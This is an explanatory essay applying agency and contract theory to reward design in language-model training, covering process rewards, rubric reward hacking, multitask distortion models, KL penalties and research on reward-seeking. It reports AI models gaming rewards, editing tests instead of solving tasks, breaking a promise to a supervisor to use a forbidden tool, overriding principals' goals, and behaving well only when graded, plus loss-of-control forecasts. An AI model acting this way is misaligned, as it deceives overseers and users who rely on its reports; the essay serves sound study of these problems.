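The reward model trained on outcomes judged steps fairly well. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels, which recorded whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to learn to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself.

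In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and many more labels, about 800,000 for the steps in 75,000 solutions. They used reward models to choose among up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems, not to train the problem-solving model. The reward model trained on the step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote.

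Less than two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that its model, trained without a process reward model, solved 97.3% of the same 500 problems in a single attempt.

### Why DeepSeek did without step scores

DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on and gave three reasons for dropping them:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive at scale.
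3. The policy learns to exploit the reward model. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes additional computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. This fits the results of Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward model only to choose among attempts. Training keeps changing a policy in whatever direction raises its score, so there are many more chances for the reward model's mistakes to be exploited. DeepSeek judged the benefits during training small for the added computing, but cautioned that its failures don't prove the method can't work. Rewarding only outcomes can require more attempts, and Jia and colleagues derived an upper limit on the increase.

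DeepSeek had a similar problem with tree search, the method that the Go program AlphaGo used. Tree search needs a model that estimates how promising an unfinished answer is, and the company found such a model hard to train. Text also has far more possible continuations than a board game.

*Stop Summation* (2025) documents how policies exploit step scores. When training added up the scores of all steps, the policy learned to write more steps that discussed the problem and fewer that tried to solve it, since an attempt could be wrong. Some policies produced almost no steps at all. The reward model scored each step without seeing what came next, so it gave high scores to empty openings even when no solution followed. Adding a reward for the correct final answer helped, but the run still collapsed at training step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores.

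### Error detection learned from outcomes

The September 2026 study *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to judge steps without giving it step labels. The model reasons in writing about someone else's solution and labels each step before giving a verdict, but only the verdict affects its reward.

Training on 3,200 examples raised one small model's score from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and another's from 60.3 to 85.2, on a mathematics benchmark where the model has to find the first wrong step. Two large commercial models scored about 79 without special training. The gains were much smaller on agent tasks, such as answering questions with web searches. The two benchmarks use different measures, so these gains are not directly comparable, but less of the improvement on verdicts carried over to steps in agent tasks than in mathematics.

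Their theory helps explain the difference. It gives a lower limit on how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

All terms are in bits. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the verdict before it reasons. The second reflects how often its final verdict is still wrong. The third is the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the model were told which steps were correct.

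Suppose the model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a solution is right, and 5% of its verdicts are wrong, which subtracts 0.29 bits. In mathematics, a solution with only correct steps nearly always has a correct answer, so the third term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.71 bits of information about the steps. In an agent task, knowing which steps were correct might still leave a 20% chance of misjudging the result. The third term is then 0.72 bits, which leaves nothing after the subtraction, so the reasoning is no longer guaranteed to contain any information about the steps.

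An agent can fail without taking any step that is clearly wrong. It may stop searching too early, rely on too little evidence or never take a necessary action. If it books a flight without checking whether the traveller needs a visa, labels on the steps it took won't show the missing one. Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics is a special case, since wrong steps there usually lead to wrong answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

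The method can fail even in mathematics. One model's verdicts kept improving while its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. Another model's step score rose by 13.9 points when it could write out its reasoning before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it could not.

### Rubrics and model judges

Many step rewards that researchers proposed in 2026 rely on rubrics, which are lists of criteria in ordinary language. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes the basic method. A judging model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. If so, the answer earns that criterion's points.

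A rubric for a medical question might give two points for asking about allergies and one for stating the dose. If the training program applies the total to the whole answer, a useless step in a good answer gets as much credit as the useful ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a move towards step-level scores that avoid this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge also identifies which step each criterion applies to. The program compares the points for that step with those in other attempts at the same question, and credits only the words in that step. The reward for a correct final answer remains separate, and the rubric's share is limited, which should reduce the damage if the policy learns to fool the judge.

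*ARCO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work in many steps. An open model about as large as the agent writes criteria for each step and scores the step against them. This model trains alongside the agent, so the criteria can change as the agent's behaviour changes, without an outside judge.

A rubric makes judging easier by replacing a vague question, such as whether a step was good, with specific ones, such as whether the agent asked about allergies. But someone still has to know which criteria matter, and a rubric that leaves out important ones has the same limits as an incomplete checklist. The judge may also know less than the agent, which in Raith's model is a reason to pay partly for output.

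### When steps are easier to judge than results

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. But a poor measure of results does not make the steps easier to judge, so the designer has to consider separately how well the results can be measured and how well the steps can be judged.

Steps are easier to judge when each has to follow a known rule, as in algebra. Judging steps is also useful when the result would come too late. For example, people know before seeing the outcome that an agent should not delete a customer's only backup. Step feedback also helps when an agent could influence the measure of its own success. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has a reason to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people evaluate each action separately, a later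 change in users' preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it.

Results are easier to judge than steps when the results are quick to measure and the method requires expertise. A designer can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area without knowing how to lay one out, but would need an expert to judge whether a particular placement was sensible. Results are also the better guide when a step's value depends on what follows, as when a chess player sacrifices a queen, or when the agent may discover methods that no judge has seen.

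For some work, such as long-form writing, both the steps and the outcome are hard to judge. DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples for tasks without a reliable reward, and limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred updates to reduce reward hacking.

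## Unmeasured quality in reward models

Designers often score long-form writing and other open-ended work with a rubric or a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score answers. Either can give a high score to a complete, polite answer that contains a plausible but false statement. Training on such a score is like paying teachers based on a test that measures their students' basic skills but not their reasoning.

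Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee events, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, except that designers are limited by what known training methods can implement rather than by what courts can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore consider misspecified rewards routine and largely unavoidable.

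They also apply the multitask model. Fetching coffee, for example, is more than one task because it includes not hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for accommodating other drivers. They suggest that if the reward for cooperative driving is unreliable, the designer may have to reward speed less than she could. They offer no formal model of this, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still called the implications of incomplete contracting for language models underexplored.

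### When a missing quality can cost everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward is certain to do harm in the end. In their model, a person values every attribute of the world, but the reward covers only some of them. A robot keeps changing the world to raise the reward as far as limited resources allow. They prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the reward includes, under these conditions:

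1. The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute always uses up resources.
2. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
3. At least one attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough.

In an invented example, two attributes, x and y, have a sum that cannot exceed zero. Each is worth 1 − e^(−attribute) to the person, so each further increase in an attribute adds less value and each further decrease removes more. The reward depends only on x.

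| x (in the reward) | y (missing) | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |

Raising x helps at first and then does harm that grows without limit. This unlimited harm depends on the third condition, since the value would never drop below −1.1 if y could not fall below −1. The first condition is also strong, because it requires that the robot can always gain on a rewarded attribute by giving up some of an unrewarded one. This rules out work where the rewarded quality depends on the unrewarded one.

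Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can avoid this harm, even when its reward omits attributes that matter, by leaving those attributes unchanged. A person can also keep improving the outcome by revising the reward often enough, provided the robot does not waste resources.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI more directly. They start from five axioms:

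1. An answer has N qualities, at least two.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. Combining tools creates new qualities, such as whether the agent passes one tool's output correctly to another. With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs that interact.

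The principal's payoff is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by a true weight w. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it maximised a similar sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

scored quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unscored quality: (1 − λ)w

Here r is the quality's weight in the reward. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by goals the agent has already absorbed from the principal.

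Suppose an answer's completeness and accuracy each equal the square root of the effort spent on it, total effort is 1, and both true weights are 1. The reward gives completeness a weight of 1 and ignores accuracy, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 and 0.5. The agent therefore divides effort in proportion to the squared weights, so completeness gets 0.8 and accuracy 0.2. The total value is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, compared with 1.41 for the ideal equal split. Accuracy gets less than half of its ideal effort, but the total value falls by only about 5%.

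Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index as its effective weight divided by its true weight, which gives 1 for completeness and 0.5 for accuracy. Every unscored quality has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest in the model. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into such a quality, and puts in less if both the ideal plan and the agent's plan include some effort on every quality.

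They are also wrong to state that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, because a quality's index matters only in comparison with the others. If completeness had a reward weight of 0.8 in the example, its index would be 0.9, yet it would get 0.76 of the effort instead of 0.5 because accuracy's index is even lower.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

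Wang and Huang assume λ rather than derive it. In the example, the loss is 0.1% if λ is 0.1 and 23% if it is 0.9. They propose to estimate λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but this requires an agent that has already been trained, and more training may change λ. The ranking of the qualities is more robust because the index rises with r/w for any λ. A designer could therefore use the ranking to find the qualities most at risk, but not to predict how much they will decline.

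The fixed budget also makes all qualities compete, although some tasks make each other easier. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) call such tasks complements in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*. Suppose half of each unit of effort on completeness also counts towards accuracy, because research for a fuller answer turns up mistakes. The ideal plan is then to put all the effort into completeness, and the agent does so. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the problem but maintain that some under-investment remains unless the link is perfect, whereas a link of one half removes it in this example.

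A quality can improve during training and still fall short of what the principal would choose. If training quadrupled the effort budget in the original example, accuracy would get 0.8 units of effort, more than the 0.5 it would have had under an ideal split of the old budget.

Wang and Huang's most pessimistic result follows from the fifth axiom. They prove that the share of qualities covered by evaluation falls to zero as tools are added if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050, so a team that adds five checks per tool could cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. The result does not follow if spending grows as fast as the number of combinations, since a team that always checks half of the combinations keeps its coverage near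 half. Wang and Huang acknowledge this exception but think such spending would be too expensive to sustain. Automated test-writing might make evaluation cheaper.

They then conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but this follows only under a further assumption about the reward's weights. The table extends the square-root example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ still at 0.5.

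| Share of qualities scored | Loss if each scored quality has a weight of 1 | Loss if the reward's total weight stays equal to the total true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

With ordinary weights, the loss approaches zero as coverage falls, because the agent spends nearly all its effort on unscored qualities and divides it evenly among them. The loss approaches 100% only if the total reward stays the same as the number of scored qualities falls.

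A single overall score can cover many qualities, because coverage depends on which qualities affect the score. Wang and Huang also dispute this, arguing that such a score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the reward in their model is a single sum, and a sum with the right weight on every quality would remove the distortion.

Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether its unscored qualities get worse. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) calculates a distortion index inspired by theirs, but it uses a different formula and a rule of thumb for the number of tools, so its results would not test their predictions. The training studies below did not calculate the index in advance, so they provide evidence only for or against the general claim that unscored qualities get worse.

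### Training runs that made unscored qualities worse

The clearest case comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubrics as the reward. Three stronger models compared its medical answers with those of the original model. These judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they judged without them.

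On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something unwanted. Given those weights, the scores moved in the direction multitask theory predicts. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, used other models as judges and did not vary the rubrics' weights to test whether they caused the changes.

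Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on mathematics, structured output, tool use and multiple-choice questions. The training did not reward the choice of language. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 48.7% to 84.8%, but when it answered questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

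Neglect may not be the whole explanation. In early training, answers in the Latin alphabet earned 0.168 more reward on average than answers in Indian scripts, so the reward may have favoured English without anyone intending it. Some abilities that the reward did not score also improved, including translation into Indian languages. A separate run added training in Indian languages and a language reward. It did better on the passages but lost about 14 points on a general-knowledge test and 13 on coding. Raj and colleagues changed several things at once in that run, so the language reward may not have caused the losses.

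Other results show that the direction of the effect depends on the reward. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a small model's score for following instructions fell from 29.2 to 26.9 when it trained on a learned reward model, but rose to about 33 when another model judged its answers, with or without a rubric. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that three rewards with uneven weights did worse than another reward on every quality, including the ones they emphasised. Shifting effort toward the emphasised qualities would have improved them, so it can't explain this result. The model's attempts may have differed too little on those qualities for it to learn from the differences.

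### Weaker incentives in training

Economists recommend weak incentives on measured work when important work goes unmeasured. Designers can do something similar by increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, so raising β works like lowering a piece rate.

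Suppose a model can give a poor answer, which scores 0, a good answer, which scores 2, or a padded answer, which scores 3. The good answer is worth 2 to the user, and the other two are worth nothing. The starting policy gives poor answers 60% of the time, good ones 39% and padded ones 1%.

| β | Good answers | Padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 16% |
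| 0.2 | 21% | 79% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 100% |

A moderate penalty works best here, but the designer could not find it by watching the average score, because that keeps rising as β falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general version called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a reward that contains very little information about what the designer wants can improve on an uninformed policy if optimisation is weak enough. The theorem establishes that such a reward and penalty exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

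The penalty also differs from a fixed wage. A builder on a fixed wage is willing to do the mix of work that the owner asks for, whereas a strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour, good or bad. The penalty therefore protects an unscored quality only if the starting policy already has it.

The penalty has often done little to reduce reward hacking in experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried weights of 0.001 to 0.1 and found about as much reward hacking as without a penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results by steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. Periodically replacing the starting policy in the penalty with a more recent one also helped, even though this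 lets the model move further from where it began.

Designers can also stop training early. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that training on a reward model usually brings real gains at first. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training reward did not reveal the decline. They developed a warning signal that compares the probabilities the model gives to answers with and without the rubric in view. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the stronger judges.

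But those judges used the same rubric. With a strong grader, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Stopping training when this signal stops improving can limit how much the model exploits grading mistakes, but it would not have protected qualities that the rubric left out.

Another option is to lower the weight of the reward that is easiest to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) combined a reward for correct mathematics with a deliberately flawed one for negative answers. The smaller of their two main models eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight they tried on the flawed reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, and only 2–3% of its answers were correct.

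This is partly because DeepSeek's training method scales rewards by their spread within each group. When every answer in a group is wrong, answers that earn only the side reward get the same advantage whether it is worth 1 or 0.1. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a different remedy, ignoring randomly chosen criteria during training, but it did not prevent the collapse when Li and colleagues tried it with three rewards.

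Li and colleagues had more success when they gave the side reward only for correct answers. When the side reward was for brevity, the larger model solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when they added the two rewards together and 63% when they rewarded correctness alone. Giving the brevity reward only for correct answers made the model's answers 44% shorter than rewarding correctness alone. This method requires a reliable check of the quality the designer wants to protect, so it can't help with a quality that the reward doesn't measure at all.

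## How an agent formed by its reward differs from one paid to work

A shop that doubles its sales commission on Monday can expect its staff to behave differently that day. They already want money, and the new contract only changes how they can earn it. Contract theory takes the agent's wants as given and is used to work out what to pay for. Training a machine-learning agent with rewards usually works more slowly and has a deeper effect, because it changes the agent itself.

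A designer can therefore try to train a model to care about poorly measured goals, whereas Chaigneau's firms had to find managers who already did. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on a wide range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results with one open model, which improved even in subject areas left out of the training. They got much weaker results with other models, and suspect that their training data were not good enough or that newer models had less room to improve.

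### What happens to the constraints

In the linear model, the agent takes the job because of the salary and works because of the piece rate. Nothing in training corresponds to the salary. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, so a policy that gets 101 for a correct answer and 100 for a wrong one learns the same thing as it would from 1 and 0. A worker would much prefer the larger sums and would be less likely to quit, but a policy has no outside offer that the designer needs to match.

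Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's rewards to prevent shirking. They add that nobody can be sure what an agent trained by machine learning is optimising. Even an agent that doesn't dislike work may skip it if a shortcut earns the same reward.

Limited liability doesn't rule out severe penalties in training, since a reward can be negative. But such penalties may still fail, because they work by deterring a worker who knows about them in advance. Suppose that cheating adds 0.1 to the reward, an inspector checks one attempt in 1,000, and a worker caught cheating loses 200. Cheating then lowers the average reward by 0.1, so a risk-neutral worker who knows the terms will be honest.

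Suppose a policy cheats in half of its attempts, and DeepSeek's method trains it in groups of 16. In about 99% of groups, the inspector checks none of the eight cheats, and training makes cheating more likely. When the inspector catches one, that attempt gets an advantage of about −3.9. A penalty of 2 million would give the same advantage, because the method divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Training therefore favours cheating however large the penalty is. Without this division, the updates would be correct on average but very noisy.

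Enforcing the reward scheme is no problem during training, because the training program applies every reward itself. When training ends, developers usually stop adjusting the model, and its actions no longer earn any reward. A salesperson whose commission stopped would probably sell less, but a model keeps the habits it learned in training without further reward. Its developer can't redirect it just by changing the reward, and has to give it new instructions or train it again. The loss of reward would affect the model's behavior only if it had come to pursue reward during training.

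### Does a trained system want its reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with reward need not pursue reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats one of Turner's examples, an AI with an internal computation that makes it grab any trash near the centre of its view. When grabbing trash leads to reward, training strengthens this computation. The AI can learn to collect trash reliably without having any concept of reward.

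On this view, a reward works less like a wage than like a dog breeder's choice of which dogs to breed. The dogs get faster over the generations, although no dog knows what the breeder wants. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track such changes. If a trait passes on unchanged, the equation is:

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

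Suppose half of a model's answers begin with a greeting. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Let an answer's fitness be 1.5 if it is correct and 0.5 if it is wrong. The covariance between greeting and fitness is 0.05 and the average fitness is 1, so one round of training raises the share of answers with greetings from 50% to 55%, although nobody rewards greetings. The study found the same pattern in a toy policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it.

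Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the pressure behind a harmful one. Both studies treat reward as selection, which can spread any habit that happens to accompany success, even one that earns no reward itself. An economist would not expect a commission to spread a habit that earns the salesperson nothing.

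Training could favour wanting reward as a trait. A model that works out what its grader will reward can score well on almost any task, while a habit such as grabbing trash helps on only a few. If training spreads 1,000 attempts over 100 kinds of task, a habit that suits one kind can earn reward on about ten attempts, while guessing what the grader will reward can earn it on all 1,000. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model and suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that this outcome is far from certain, and that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training might favour.

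Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with examples, most of them about a model that could cheat by writing code that only passes the tests:

| | Reasons about reward | Does not reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Doesn't cheat, because a grader would probably notice | Simply solves the task |
| Behaves in an unintended way | Cheats, because it expects a higher reward | The boat that circled for points |

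### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is high scores and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

They took two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents only described what each party liked and never showed a model acting on it. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

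grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The users always want the opposite of what the grader wants, so the model can't be doing this to please them. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognise a test.

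Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, while its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. This trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

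In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
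|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of its gap comes from how much more honest it became once it believed that honesty earned reward.

The researchers checked the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks with an outcome reward, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the tasks. This training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The check was less successful with a model the researchers had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

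The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the model in other ways. In December 2026, vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have suited it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

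The late o3 model responded to the documents before it had earned anything under the new terms, as a salesperson responds to a new commission plan. For a model like this, reward works partly like pay. A rare but severe penalty might deter it, since it can act on a penalty it has only read about. The AI that grabs trash would not react to an announced change in its reward.

The principal of a model that responds to reward in this way also has an employer's usual worry. The model may behave well because it expects someone to grade its work, and stop when it thinks nobody will. Good scores on safety tests would then be weak evidence of how it behaves unobserved.

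An agent that wants something can, however, be paid. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, and many systems with this kind of motive would settle for something that takes few resources to provide. A principal might then buy their cooperation, and the participation constraint would apply again. Redwood still expects wildly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk that people lose control of them.

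### Hanson's case for modest losses

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used agency theory to question a forecast of catastrophe by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, and some seek influence for themselves, until people can no longer steer their society. Hanson reads this as a claim that more capable agents will cause such large losses that people end up worse off than before.

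Hanson knows of no support in the literature for the claim that abler agents leave their principals worse off. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet still find that they earn only modest rents. Hanson thinks it plausible that losses grow in proportion to the value of the work. If delegation always wastes a fifth of that value, an agent who doubles it from 100 to 200 raises what is left from 80 to 160. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with abler advisers.

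The linear model supports his view. If effort became half as costly to the agent on output pay, so that c fell from 1 to 0.5, the surplus would rise from £25,000 to about £67,000. But the model's assumptions rule out harm from a more capable agent, because the agent can only supply more or less of a useful kind of effort, and a principal who offers nothing is no worse off than she would be without the agent.

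In most agency models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take, so these models can't be used to predict whether a capable system will find a disastrous action that nobody foresaw. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot whose reward omits some of what a person values can do unlimited harm.

These models usually assume that both the agent and the principal are perfectly rational. Very few include an agent who reasons better than the principal, as most forecasts of AI catastrophe do. Small changes in the assumptions can also overturn the results. In Prendergast's model, for example, the prediction about output pay reversed over part of the range once manipulation became easier in uncertain settings. A finding of modest rents among salespeople or managers may therefore not apply to AI.

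Christiano's forecast may not require unusually large rents. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence. Agency models estimate what an agent can earn, but not what it does with the money.

Hanson finds such objections too easy, because critics can fault the assumptions of any theory, and he puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. The objection about unforeseen actions is more specific, because the dispute is about whether such actions exist. Agency theory is therefore weak evidence against a catastrophe and no evidence for one. It can help more with the ordinary question of how much AI agents might earn. Harder monitoring and more complex tasks should raise their rents, while competition among agents that developers can easily copy should lower them.

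### Agents whose users cannot retrain them

A company that rents a model is more like an employer than the model's developer is. It can choose a model, instruct it, check its work and stop using it, but it usually has to accept the model's dispositions as they are. In *Of Models and Tin-Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue that this makes the principal-agent problem likely to arise even though developers train their models to behave well. In their simple online shopping task, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the principal they were shopping for.

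Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics and law of agency to them. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask permission, or whether it may hire other agents. Kolt finds the familiar problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty here, but he thinks the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. Under the leading American summary of agency law, which he cites, an agent must consent to act for the principal, and it's hard to say what would count as consent from a model.

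AI agents can be principals too. A supervising agent that divides a research project among five others may see only their summaries, so each of the five knows things the supervisor doesn't. One with a different goal can leave out whatever the supervisor would object to. This is the standard principal-agent problem with no human parties. Contracts may help here as well. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which reinforcement learners cooperated better when they could make formal contracts with each other. They also suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, which can act at superhuman speed and perhaps cheat in ways people can't detect.

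A deployed system would be more like a paid agent if it had something to gain or lose and acted accordingly, as the late o3 model acted on its beliefs about the grader. It would also need a lasting identity and a record, so that its conduct in one job could affect its chances of getting the next. Hadfield and Koh point out that the infrastructure for this is missing, and that its designers would face awkward choices, such as whether to blacklist an agent permanently for accidentally breaking one contract.

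They describe two ways to hold such agents accountable. One is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for the agent's actions. The other is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, and require it to hold assets that a court can seize. Without assets, an agent is like the farmer who could not pay for a failed nest. Seizing an agent's assets would compensate a victim, but it would deter the agent only if the agent acts to avoid losing them.

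Customers can also shape agents that want nothing at all, by keeping some and dropping others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the deployed copies of an agent as a population in which all copies face the same conditions in each generation, and those that take an unrewarded action disappear. Suppose customers reward speed in 80% of generations and caution in the rest, and every rewarded copy leaves two new ones. If a share f of the copies chooses speed, the population's long-run growth factor per generation is:

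2 × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

| Share of copies that choose speed | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.16 |
| 100% | 0 |

Speed is the better choice for any single copy, but a population that always chooses it dies out in the first generation that rewards caution. In the fastest-growing population, a fifth of the copies are cautious. To an observer, that population would look like a risk-averse agent that gives up some average reward for safety, although no copy in it is risk-averse.
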